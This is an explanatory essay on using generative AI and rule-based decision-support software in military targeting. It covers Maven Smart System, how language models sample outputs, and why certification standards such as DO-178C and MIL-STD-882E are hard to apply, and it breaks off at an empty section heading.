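# Generative AI in military decisions to use force: opacity, certification and the rule-based alternative

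## What the systems do and what certifying them means

Armed forces have used computers to help plan attacks for decades. The programs keep lists of targets, work out which weapon would destroy a given building and estimate the harm to civilians nearby. More recently, militaries and their suppliers have started adding generative models to this software. A generative model is a trained neural network that produces text or other output by repeatedly choosing a likely continuation. The main kind is the large language model, which is what ChatGPT runs on. Such a model can condense a hundred intelligence reports into a page, propose which of the vehicles they mention to look at first, or draft a plan for attacking one.

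Generative AI models make errors, and in decisions to use force an error can kill civilians. Some people think armed forces should field the models anyway, after testing and under human command. Others want them kept out of lethal decisions. A third group would use rule-based systems, which reach conclusions by applying rules that people wrote and others can read. Much of the disagreement is about opacity (the lack of a readable account of why a system gave a particular output) and whether any responsible body could certify an opaque system when lives depend on it.

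### Where the software sits in the targeting cycle

The targeting cycle is the series of steps from finding a possible target to striking it and assessing the result. Armed forces divide it up in different ways. The US Department of Defense's *JP 3-60* (2018), the American joint doctrine on targeting, has six phases, which may overlap:

1. The commander sets objectives and gives guidance on what to target.
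2. Analysts develop targets. They open an electronic folder for each person, site or piece of equipment and move it from a list of nominations to a list of candidates. A board then checks the candidate against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement.
3. Specialists match weapons to targets and estimate the effects, including collateral damage.
4. The commander approves a ranked list, and subordinate commands assign forces to it.
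5. Units plan and carry out the missions.
6. Analysts assess the damage and may recommend another strike.

Alongside the target lists, the staff keep a no-strike list of places that international law or the rules of engagement protect, such as hospitals, schools and embassies. The no-strike list and the target folders are both authoritative databases, the official records a force uses for the identity and status of targets.

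When a target turns up without warning, the staff run a faster loop inside phase five: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The same general standards of diligence apply, but the doctrine allows for the staff knowing less about the target when they strike it.

A decision-support system is software that gathers, ranks or recommends, and leaves the decision to a person. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, write that such a system can describe a situation, predict what will happen or recommend an action. They find that using these systems to set the overall goals of a campaign is still largely an aspiration. The systems are already used at later stages of the targeting cycle. During target development, a system can nominate people whose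 daily movements correlate with those of known suspects. One American start-up has advertised a chatbot that helps choose the munition for a given building. During the mission, Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system reportedly alerts its operators when a chosen person arrives at a particular place. Platforms such as the US Maven Smart System combine several of these functions.

Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, keep the term "support" because it is in common use, but point out that it implies the software strengthens the human role, when it may weaken it. A ranked list shapes the decision even if the officer is free to ignore it, because the officer looks at the top first.

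### How this differs from an autonomous weapon

The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by ..." (quoted in DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). A weapon with an override button still meets this definition if it can fire without further action by an operator. It also doesn't need to contain AI, and some people count landmines as autonomous weapons.

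Blanchard and Bruun distinguish autonomous weapons from decision-support systems by how an error leads to a death. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a civilian as a combatant will attack unless something stops it. If a decision-support system makes the same error, someone dies only if a person believes the output and acts on it. Designers therefore limit in advance what a weapon may attack, where and for how long, whereas preventing harm from a decision-support system depends almost entirely on whether users can notice a bad output and reject it.

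The difference between the two doesn't always lie in the machine itself. The American Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage, and an auto-fire mode, in which the system engages by itself. Both modes use the same radar and missile. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning, and people routinely confuse the narrower terms too.

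### How a language model produces an output

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, the network computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary. A formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The program then samples a token (draws one at random according to those probabilities), adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. The temperature, $T$, is a number that the operator chooses. A low temperature gives the top-scoring tokens a larger share of the probability, and in the limit of zero the program takes the top token every time. Many current models generate a long stretch of working before the answer, but they produce the working through the same loop.

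The scores depend on the network's weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. In training, developers run the network over an enormous body of text and, at each position, adjust the weights slightly so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Later rounds of training use example answers, ratings and tasks with checkable solutions to make some kinds of continuation more likely. Nobody writes in a rule about clinics, so if the finished model tends to produce text that steers attacks away from clinics, that tendency lies somewhere in the weights as a whole.

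Thom Hawkins and two colleagues who work for the US Army, writing for the Modern War Institute, conclude from this that a language model can't reason to a single answer. That slightly overstates the case, because a model that always picks the most probable next token can give the same answer every time, apart from some hardware effects. Consistency doesn't make the answer trustworthy, however.

### How a rule-based system produces one

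A rule-based system holds a set of facts and a set of if-then rules. The program finds a rule whose conditions match the facts, adds that rule's conclusion to the facts, and repeats until no rule adds anything new. It can log each step, which gives a chain of inference that a person can read from start to finish.

The Modern War Institute article gives the example of working out whether a unit can reach a given place by a given time. A vehicle needs a driver and fuel, the amount of fuel depends on distance and terrain, and so on. Rules suit such questions well. Problems arise when the situation contains things that nobody thought to write down. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024), which Arthur Holland Michel prepared for the International Committee of the Red Cross, cites an American army laboratory's observation that the rule-based systems of the 1980s became impossible to maintain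 once they had too many rules.

### One report, two systems

Suppose an observer sends this: "14:10. Pickup with mounted gun, stationary, 60 metres east of building B7." The authoritative database has B7 down as a clinic, and the clinic is on the no-strike list. (The example is invented, and much simpler than any real procedure.) A rule-based system has three rules:

1. If a vehicle carries a mounted weapon, treat it as a possible military vehicle.
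2. If a possible military vehicle is within 100 metres of an entry on the no-strike list, mark it "near protected site".
3. If a possible military vehicle has that mark, refer it to a collateral-damage analyst. If it doesn't, nominate it as a target.

Rule 1 applies because of the gun, and Rule 2 because of the 60 metres and the database entry for B7. Rule 3 then gives "refer".

A reviewer who opens the log the next day can see all of this. She can change the distance to 110 metres, run the rules again, and see the output change to "nominate". She can ask who picked 100 metres, and why. She may also notice that rule 1 would treat a police truck with a gun on it as a possible military vehicle, a defect that anyone reading the rule could find.

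She can't tell from the log whether there was a gun. Someone had to turn the observer's sentence into input facts, and if the observer mistook a water pump for a weapon, the log would show an equally orderly chain of inference.

Now the staff give the same report, the database entry and the three rules to a language model, and ask for one word ("refer", "nominate" or "unclear") followed by a reason. Suppose each word is one token, and their probabilities at temperature 1 are 0.62, 0.31 and 0.07. Then the model outputs "nominate", against the written rules, in about 31 runs out of 100. At temperature 0.5 the probabilities become roughly 0.79, 0.20 and 0.01. If the program always takes the most probable token, the output is "refer" every time.

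The system then generates a reason by continuing the text so far. If the draw happened to produce "nominate", what follows will probably be a reason for nominating, and it may read well. Hawkins and his co-authors report an officer's worry about this situation, in which he would have to present a plan to his commander without being able to say why the software recommended it.

The reviewer of the language model can have the exact prompt, the output, the model version, the temperature, the random seed and, if the operators logged them, the probabilities. She can rerun the case with 110 metres, and with an open model she can also have every weight. But she can't find the line where the program compared 60 with 100, because there isn't one. The system would therefore be opaque in this sense even if the supplier handed over everything it had.

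In a hybrid system, written rules limit or check what a trained model may output. The model might turn the observer's sentence into a completed form (vehicle: pickup; weapon: mounted gun; distance: 60), to which the three rules are then applied. A reviewer could read every step after the form is filled in, but not how the model got from the sentence to the form.

### Four properties that people run together

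It helps to distinguish four properties of these systems, because people who compare them often use words like "predictable", "transparent" and "reliable" as if each implied the others. A system is repeatable if it gives the same output for the same input, inspectable if a person can read how it reached that output, verified if someone has shown that it meets a written specification, and correct if its output is true of the world.

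Holland Michel's text box in the ICRC study is a good example of treating repeatability and explainability as one property. It describes rule-based systems as always giving the same output for the same input, and as "predictable and understandable". Holland Michel writes that systems that learn from data contain randomness and may give different outputs for similar inputs, and "therefore" it may be unclear why they gave a particular one. That doesn't follow, because a system can have either property without the other. Always choosing the top token removes the randomness from a language model and makes its output steadier, but no easier to explain. A program that rolls a die to break ties between two targets and logs the roll isn't repeatable, but anyone can read what it did.

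In fact a system can have any one of the four and lack the rest:

- *Repeatable only.* A language model that always takes the top token, on fixed hardware, and gives the same wrong answer about the pickup each time.
- *Inspectable only.* The die-rolling program, if nobody has checked it against a specification and its rules are bad ones.
- *Verified only.* A sampled language model behind a filter that blocks the name of any site on the no-strike list. Engineers can prove that no listed name gets through. The model remains random and opaque, and if the list is out of date it may still propose a hospital.
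- *Correct only.* A sampled language model that happens to be right about this particular vehicle.

The rules in the example do best on verification. Suppose the specification is "never nominate a vehicle within 100 metres of a site on the no-strike list". Rule 2 puts the mark on every possible military vehicle within 100 metres of a listed site, and rule 3 nominates only possible military vehicles without it. That one-sentence proof shows that the specification holds for every possible report. The sampled language model breaks the same specification on the first report. With the top-token setting it passes on that report, but the reviewer can infer almost nothing from this about the next one.

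The same proof does not show that the system's conclusions are correct. In an example from the Modern War Institute, if all birds fly and penguins are birds, then penguins fly; the logic is valid, but the conclusion is false. A military equivalent is a clinic that moved across town last month but is still listed in the database at its old address. The system will follow its rules correctly and still protect an empty building and nominate the pickup outside the new clinic as a target.

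### Verification, validation, safety cases and certification

Engineers use two words here that sound alike. Verification asks whether the system meets its specification. Validation asks whether a system that meets the specification does the job it is for, in the place where people will use it. The three rules pass verification. They might well fail validation, for instance in a town where the police drive armed pickups. (Targeting staff use "validation" differently. In the American doctrine it is the check of a candidate target against the commander's guidance and the law, so a "validated target" says nothing about software.)

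A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For a tool built on the invented example, the top claim might be that it is acceptably safe for sorting vehicle reports in the province, in daylight, for analysts who have ten minutes per report and make every nomination themselves. Smaller claims would support this one, each with its own evidence. Update logs would show that the no-strike list is never more than a day old, trials on reports from the province would show that the tool misreads fewer than a stated number in a thousand, and exercises with planted errors would show that analysts catch most of the misreadings. The case would also have to state its assumptions, such as that the enemy isn't feeding the observers false sightings, so that a critic could challenge any part of the argument.

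Certification is a responsible body's formal judgement that the evidence shows a system to be acceptable for a stated use under stated conditions. Aviation authorities, for example, can approve an aircraft for ordinary flight but not for flight in icing conditions.

The closest military equivalent in American policy is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). One of its conditions is that a weapon system has demonstrated appropriate performance, reliability and suitability "under realistic conditions". But the directive is about functions in weapon systems, and a tool that sorts reports for an analyst does not fit that category well.

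Under this definition, a language model can be certified only for a stated use. The harm an error can do depends on where in the targeting cycle the output goes and who checks it, and the same model might be used both to summarise maintenance records and to rank people for attack. Verification also needs a specification. A general-purpose model comes with its developer's broad policies on behaviour, but only the stated use can settle what to do about a pickup 60 metres from a clinic.

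Evidence from one situation also transfers poorly to another. US Department of Defense doctrine already requires planners to treat every estimate of an ordinary weapon's effect as specific to the situation, because fairly small changes in the targeting can make the estimate inaccurate. There is more reason for this caution with a language model, since a new model version, a reworded prompt or a different province may each shift the probabilities, and the old trials then describe a system that the analysts are no longer using.

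Certifying a tool also doesn't settle whether any particular strike was lawful. In the ICRC study, Holland Michel imagines a series of strikes, all recommended by a system, that harm no civilians. He argues that if nobody in the chain of command understood the system, and they trusted it only because of its record, that record alone couldn't prove that they had met their legal obligations. American doctrine likewise bars commanders from deciding "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process" whether to carry out a strike that may harm civilians.

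## The case for fielding generative models under test and human command

People who want to field generative models in targeting generally accept that the models make mistakes. They argue that human staffs make mistakes too, and that without the models, a staff decides slowly and leaves much of its intelligence unread. They therefore think a force should test a model on the job it will do, leave each decision to strike with a commander, and use the model if the results are better than what the staff achieves alone. Some would field a model only under strict conditions. Others, including the current leadership of the US Department of Defense, worry more about fielding it too late.

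### What Maven Smart System does

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, starting with software that recognises objects in drone video. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data-analysis company Palantir took over. Matt Mande and Gregory Allen describe the main product in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Maven Smart System puts many kinds of intelligence on one map. AI models draw yellow boxes around possible targets in satellite and drone footage. A user can pick one, compare nearby aircraft and other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, then order the strike and watch the result. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179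 data sources, according to Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the project.

Most of this doesn't need a language model. The yellow boxes come from computer vision, which uses networks trained on labelled images to recognise objects. Palantir adds language models in a separate software layer that lets users ask questions about documents in plain English, set up assistants and build small functions that run on a model. The model was Anthropic's Claude, which Palantir brought to classified networks under a partnership it announced in November 2024. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, told Manson that language models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action. He said they can also find patterns over time in thousands of computer-vision detections.

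Accounts of what Claude did in the 2026 war with Iran differ. In CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war*, a source who knows the system says its main task was to sift and summarise large numbers of intelligence reports, while people ran the targeting. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* cites a *Washington Post* report that Maven suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Both accounts could be true, because the *Post* was describing Maven as a whole, and parts of it other than Claude may have ranked the targets. The difference matters because systems are certified for particular uses.

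Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025 and more than 100,000 by September 2026, the latter figure according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The Marine Corps widened its access on 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). The argument for fielding generative models doesn't depend on Claude. The Pentagon has ordered its suppliers to remove Claude after a dispute over contract terms, but it has also signed agreements with OpenAI, Google and SpaceX to put their technology on classified networks.

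### What the figures count

GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) reports Manson's claim that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it had language models, and 5,000 with them. In her book, an anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the US government, credits language models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from computer vision. Both statements may come from one source, since the ratio is the same.

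GZERO Media doesn't define "process". It could mean anything from putting a candidate on a screen to completing the folder and the checks that American doctrine requires before a strike. Other people's figures count different things:

- Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News in March 2026 that the military was processing roughly a thousand "potential targets" a day and striking most of them.
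- Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said the same month that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. Over a full day that would be 24,000.
- US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before Maven. Manson is more careful. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, she says that the number "doesn't have to be because of AI".

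So the 5,000 is best read as a claim about how many candidates the system can handle. It isn't a count of strikes, and none of these numbers is an error rate. (CBS News could not establish whether Claude had any part in the strike that hit a girls' school in Iran on 28 February.)

Another claim is that AI lets a much smaller staff do the same work. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a famously efficient targeting cell from the Iraq war, with about 20 people where the earlier cell had more than 2,000. This is a large gain even if the comparison is rough. But the exercise series began well before Palantir announced its partnership with Anthropic, so much of the gain probably came from computer vision and from replacing many separate systems with one. The exercises are therefore weak evidence about what generative models add.

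### Why supporters think waiting is worse

The simplest argument is that there is more data than staffs can read. Some American drones filmed around the clock in Iraq and Afghanistan, and nobody reviewed the footage. The chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to look through one day of the company's images. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, says people used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. Leaving intelligence unread can also kill civilians, because an unopened report may mention that a clinic has moved. However, these examples support computer vision better than language models. The case for a language model has to rest on text such as intelligence reports, intercepted messages and captured documents.

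Supporters also argue that slow decisions lead to deaths. Manson recounts an early trial in Somalia in which an algorithm spotted a person hiding in the bushes whom none of the analysts had seen. In a live operation, that could have saved the soldiers nearby. Aaron McLean, an analyst for CBS News, points to Israeli missile defence, where hundreds of drones and missiles can arrive within a few hours and no human team can decide in time which to intercept. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) cites General Colin Powell's rule that a commander should decide with between 40 and 70 percent of the information, because decisions made after that point tend to come too late.

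The strength of this argument depends on the kind of target. An incoming missile leaves no time, but a missile-defence system solves a narrow physical problem and does not need a language model. A mobile launcher may leave an hour. A headquarters building that has been on a target list for weeks will usually still be there tomorrow, so saving a day adds much less to anyone's safety.

The argument that bears most directly on opacity is that human judgement is opaque too. An officer can give reasons for a decision, but nobody can inspect the process that produced it, and the reasons may be partly made up afterwards. Staffs also suffer from groupthink and from wanting to please the boss, and an article from Harvard's Belfer Center suggests that AI agents could reduce the influence of both on war planning. Headquarters haven't held their older software to a high standard either. Probasco and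 colleagues cite a review which found that researchers had adequately validated few tactical or operational models other than physics-based ones. Commanders get these models anyway, as aids to thinking. If a force accepts officers it can't inspect and campaign models that nobody has adequately validated, it seems odd to reject a language model just because it is opaque. On this view, the fair test is whether staffs with the model make fewer serious errors than staffs without it.

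An evaluator could in principle run that test by giving several hundred staged cases with known answers to comparable teams with and without the model, then counting the protected sites each team nominated as targets and the real targets it missed. None of the Maven figures above comes from such a comparison.

The comparison must also account for volume. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a staff working alone wrongly nominates 4 targets in 100, and a staff with a model only 2 in 100. At 1,000 nominations a day, the model cuts the wrong ones from 40 to 20. But if the model also lets the staff make 5,000 nominations a day, 100 will be wrong. When volume rises fivefold, the error rate must fall at least fivefold to keep the total from rising. A supporter can answer that a faster campaign might end the war sooner and do less harm overall, but that is a prediction about the war, which no test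 of the model could confirm.

The comparison also leaves out a force's need to find out why the remaining errors happened, so beating the human error rate would not be quite enough. After a mistaken American strike in Kabul in 2021, a review reconstructed what the analysts saw and what they assumed. People's accounts of their own reasoning are fallible, but investigators can question them, compare them with each other and change the procedure. A contributor to the defence website War on the Rocks, who favours using AI in targeting, says a system that nominates targets in a way nobody can trace would prevent this kind of learning from mistakes.

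Finally, supporters say that adversaries won't wait. Australian defence scientists wrote in 2020 that enemies who adopt such technology would probably decide much faster, and China's army has asked developers for software to help battalion and company commanders make decisions. Many of the technology's advocates told Manson that it would help deter or win a war. The War on the Rocks contributor calls the reasoning "not necessarily wrong" but incomplete, because an armed force could match its rivals' speed by removing the oversight that earns it the trust of allies and voters. The argument also depends on the tools working, since an enemy gains little by being first to field an unreliable model.

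### Fielding with conditions

In The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, a former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency makes the same point with a scene from *The Hunt for Red October*. A Soviet captain switches off his torpedoes' safety features to gain an edge, and one torpedo misses its target, turns round and sinks his own submarine.

Probasco and colleagues at Georgetown University set out the most detailed conditions for fielding. They write that using language models for decision support is not inherently inappropriate, provided that commanders ask whether the system has a well-defined scope, whether its training data support its conclusions, and what the operator and the machine can do reliably as a team.

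Scope matters because a model can fail when conditions differ from those in its training data. For example, a model that learns to find flooded buildings in aerial images of Houston may do badly in Germany, where the landscape looks different. This is a particular concern with language models that companies present as an all-purpose "battle buddy". In some demonstrations, one assistant identifies enemy units, analyses intelligence, drafts courses of action and sends commands to a drone. Users cannot tell which of these tasks anyone has tested, and they will probably try others.

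The paper contrasts the data available for predicting weather and uprisings. Forecasters have vast numbers of measurements and good physical laws, and still can't predict the weather much more than a week ahead. Uprisings follow no such laws, and there are at most a few hundred past cases to learn from. The paper therefore distinguishes between a system that displays "there is a 90% chance of an uprising" and one that tells the user that unrest followed in 90% of past cases with the same three indicators. The number is the same, but the second display lets an officer ask how many cases there were and whether this one resembles them.

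The paper ends with five recommendations, and a report from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, CSET, makes nearly the same ones:

1. Commanders should set the time, place and circumstances in which staff may use a system, and withdraw permission when conditions change. They already do something similar with rules of engagement.
2. Operators should train on the system's limits, and those who take part in lethal decisions should pass an examination.
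3. Commanders should recertify each unit's use of the system frequently or continuously, with the help of performance logs and outside evaluators.
4. Each unit should have an officer responsible for AI safety.
5. That officer should record errors and harms, and the armed forces should consider publishing some of the reports.

As Probasco and colleagues point out, all five proposals are about people. They rest on the assumption that technical fixes will not be enough and that humans are the last line of defence. This makes them practical, since a commander can adopt most of them without waiting for progress in computer science. But the certification they describe mainly covers the unit and its operators. A well-trained unit with good logs might still be using a model that misreads one report in fifty, so someone would also have to measure the model's error rate.

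The former official writing in The Cipher Brief wants such measurements and proposes accrediting models for one use at a time, with statistical scores for accuracy under mission conditions, instead of seeking a blanket "safe for government" seal. A general model might organise the work while narrower tools or ordinary functions, each with its own test record, carry it out, which is close to a hybrid system. In the example of the pickup near the clinic, a force could accredit a language model to turn the observer's sentence into a form without accrediting it to nominate targets.

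The former official would take the standard from Directive 3000.09, but that directive covers weapon systems, so the Pentagon would first have to extend it to software that only advises. Ten uses of a model that its supplier replaces every month would also need 120 accreditations a year, unless testers could show that some of the old evidence still applied to the new version.

Some uses would be much easier to accredit than others. CSET has studied how decision-support software could speed up artillery ammunition resupply and the 72-hour cycle for planning air sorties. An error in an ammunition order can be serious, but people usually have time to catch it before anyone dies.

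### Putting speed first

The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, has set different priorities. In its AI strategy of 9 January (Department of War, 2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth tells commanders that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment is how closely a model's behaviour matches what its developers and users intend.) He wants the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying them. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. On a plain reading, this would include Directive 3000.09, because it is department policy.

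Hegseth's view of testing is less clear. He calls for eliminating "blockers to" a list that includes data sharing, hiring, and "test and evaluation and certification". Read literally, this means removing whatever slows testing down. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he sees testing and certification as blockers themselves.

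The best argument for this approach is that people learn from using things. Hegseth wants to put AI in operators' hands, gather feedback within days and issue updates faster than an enemy can adapt. Models have improved quickly, so a force that takes a year to approve one will be using a worse model than it could have had, and will make some errors that the newer model would have avoided. The Georgetown researchers don't estimate the harm from that delay in their proposals, and they probably should.

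Learning from use works well when failures are obvious and do little harm, as when an office assistant books the wrong room. In targeting, feedback is slow and poor. The force that carried out a strike may not learn for weeks, if ever, that it hit the wrong building. The measures in the strategy's unclassified text don't help much with this problem. Hegseth asks for figures on deployment speed, cycle time, usage and mission impact, but not error rates, and says that the usage and impact figures should largely decide which tools get funded.

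The department still plans to test its AI and keep humans in command. In June 2026 it announced Agent Network, a set of software agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user). According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders "within seconds". The department also promises rigorous testing and says the software will not select or strike targets autonomously.

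The software takes a few seconds to produce options, but the department doesn't specify how long a commander should take to examine them. There are doubts about supervision too. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, a defence intelligence security official from outside the programme describes great enthusiasm for agents across the department, but concedes that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge. Continuous recertification would require such tracking.

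### A standing critic

If software produces targets faster than people can review them, another option is to have software do some of the reviewing. The War on the Rocks contributor starts from the thousand strikes in the first day of the Iran war, which would allow about 86 seconds per decision if they were made one at a time. Twenty teams working in parallel around the clock would each have nearly half an hour per target, which still isn't long for a decision that may involve a crowded neighbourhood.

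The proposal is to run an AI system as a "live red team" that checks every targeting recommendation for legal, ethical and strategic flaws. It might find relevant precedents, warn that an ally would object or describe the expected collateral damage. British targeting doctrine separates the legal adviser's question of whether a strike would be lawful from the policy adviser's question of whether it should go ahead. In the contributor's hypothetical example, a wanted commander is in a compound near a cultural site and is also in secret ceasefire talks. A strike might be lawful and still wreck the talks. Software could remind tired staff of the talks, but a person would have to weigh them against the chance of losing the target.

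This idea is attractive because a critic can be useful without being right every time, but it must not raise too many false alarms. In the invented case of 5,000 nominations a day, 100 of them wrong, a critic that flagged 80 of the wrong ones and 10 percent of the 4,900 sound ones would give the staff 570 flags a day, 490 of them false alarms. Officers who find that about six in seven flags are mistaken may start to dismiss them all. If they trust the critic too much, they may treat the absence of a flag as approval, which is a form of automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, or despite what one's own check shows).

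The critic's errors also need to differ from those of the system it checks. Two copies of the same model may misread an ambiguous report in the same way. A critic from another supplier would help with that, but not with bad data. If both systems rely on a database that still lists the clinic at its old address, the critic will have no reason to flag a strike on its new address.

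## The case that generative models cannot be certified for lethal decisions

Some safety engineers object to judging a language model mainly by its results, as supporters of fielding one want to do. They point out that nobody approves an airliner's software on results alone, because tests can cover only a small share of the situations in which it will be used. For the rest, certifiers rely on the design, which people wrote down and others can check. A language model has no written design for the behaviour that matters in lethal decisions. The engineers conclude that a force can't certify one for work in which errors kill, even if it does well in trials.

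Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has made this case at length. She worked on safety in nuclear, defence and aviation systems before joining OpenAI, which she has since left for the institute, a research organisation. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) argue that AI companies have borrowed the vocabulary of safety engineering and changed its meaning. To an engineer, a system is safe if it doesn't harm people or its surroundings beyond a tolerable level. AI companies often use "safety" to refer to other things, such as whether a model follows its developers' intentions or whether its abilities could spread to the wrong people. A model could do well on both measures and still endanger civilians by misreading the address of a clinic.

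### One requirement, step by step

Engineers building a conventional system to meet the requirement "never nominate a protected site" would make it precise, analyse the hazards, trace the requirement into design and code, test the parts and freeze the result.

The requirement that a system never nominate a protected site is hard to make precise. "Protected site" could mean every entry on the no-strike list or every building that the law protects, and a program can look up only the first. "Never" has to be replaced with a maximum failure rate, because sensors, networks and people all fail sometimes. Khlaaf and West use safety integrity levels as an example, a scale for how often a protective function may fail when needed. At level 2 it may fail 0.1 to 1 percent of the time, and at level 4, the strictest, 0.001 to 0.01 percent. Suppose, for illustration, that a system handles 1,000 reports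 a day that involve protected sites. Level 2 would allow one to ten wrong nominations a day, and level 4 would allow one every 10 to 100 days.

Khlaaf and West agree with Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis, that engineers should measure a risk and democratic institutions should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, Starr suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the ordinary risk of living. Khlaaf and West find no agreed threshold for military AI. A rule-based system would need one too, so this first gap isn't specific to language models.

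Next, engineers ask how the system could break the requirement and how bad the result would be. The American military does this under the Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), a system safety standard for the whole Department of Defense. Engineers rate the severity of each hazard, with "catastrophic", the worst category, covering any that could kill someone. They then judge how much control the software has over the hazard. According to a briefing from NDIA, an American defence-industry association, severity and control together give a criticality index, which determines how much analysis and testing the software needs.

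*MIL-STD-882E* sets fairly mild requirements for decision-support software. It classes software that gives operators safety-related information for their decisions as "influential". If the hazard is catastrophic, such software gets an index of 3, where 1 is the most demanding. Engineers must analyse the requirements and the architecture and run in-depth safety tests, but they needn't analyse the code. Even if they skip these tasks, the software can still be fielded if the programme manager documents and accepts a medium risk. So under the main American standard, "cannot be certified" may in practice mean that an official has to formally accept the risk.

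That mild rating assumes that a person really decides. If officers approve nearly everything, the software is close to controlling the strike and fits a higher category better. The index could then rise to 1, and engineers would also have to analyse the detailed design and the code. For this reason, Khlaaf calls the separation between decision-support systems and autonomous weapons "pretty superficial in practice" in *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, an August 2026 Democracy Now! interview. Whether she is right depends on how often officers catch errors.

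Hazard analysis is also harder with a language model. An engineer can list how the three rules about the pickup might fail to protect a clinic. The observer might misjudge the distance, the list might have the old address, or somebody might type 10 metres instead of 100. Each failure belongs to one part of the system and suggests a remedy. In a language model, a single network processes the report, finds the clinic, compares the distances and produces the word "refer" or "nominate". It may go wrong because of an odd abbreviation, a sentence elsewhere in the prompt, or something that nobody can identify. Engineers can write "model gives wrong output" in their diagram, but they can't break that failure down much further.

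The contrast is sharpest in the tracing step. DO-178C, the core standard for airborne software, uses five development assurance levels, from A (a failure could be catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety), according to a glossary by The Air Current, an aviation news service. At levels A to C, engineers break each high-level requirement into low-level ones detailed enough to program from, then record which source code implements which requirement. They also trace the code back to the requirements, so that no code is in the program without a reason.

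For the protected sites, a low-level requirement might be "compare each candidate's coordinates with every entry on the no-strike list, and reject any within 100 metres". A rule-based program can do this in a few lines that an inspector can read. A language model also has source code, but that code multiplies numbers and samples tokens, and it would be the same if the model were trained for a different task. An inspector could certify that the multiplication is correct, but whatever steers the model away from clinics is in the weights, and nobody wrote a low-level requirement for any weight. In its notice *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025), the Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military aviation, identifies low-level requirements and their verification as the main place where AI differs from traditional software.

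DO-178C also requires engineers to write tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code those tests exercise. At level C the tests must run every statement, and at levels B and A they must also try each outcome of every decision in the code. Code that no test reaches may perform a function that isn't in the requirements. This measure is nearly useless for a language model, because the network performs much the same operations on every input. One prompt can exercise almost all of the code without showing how the model will handle the next prompt.

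Engineers can't test the parts of a language model separately. With a rule-based program, they can test the distance function on thousands of pairs of coordinates and then rely on it in every report. A language model has no separate distance function, so testers can only check whole outputs, and there are statistical limits to what a run of correct outputs shows about later ones.

Finally, engineers freeze the configuration by recording the exact version of everything the evidence describes and controlling any change to it. A language model can pass this step if the force holds the weights and fixes the prompt, the temperature, the hardware and any documents the system adds to the prompt. Updating the model is harder than updating traceable code, because retraining may shift every weight and the careful course is then to repeat all the tests. An engineer who changes 100 metres to 150 in traceable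 code can find the affected tests and rerun only those.

Configuration control also requires records of use, because a military that doesn't know whether it used a system in a strike can't know which version it used. In February 2024, an American airstrike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A top US official said at the time that the strikes used AI targeting. When Airwars, which investigates civilian harm, and The Independent looked into his death, a military spokesperson claimed that the US had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific strikes.

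### What the aviation standard for machine learning admits

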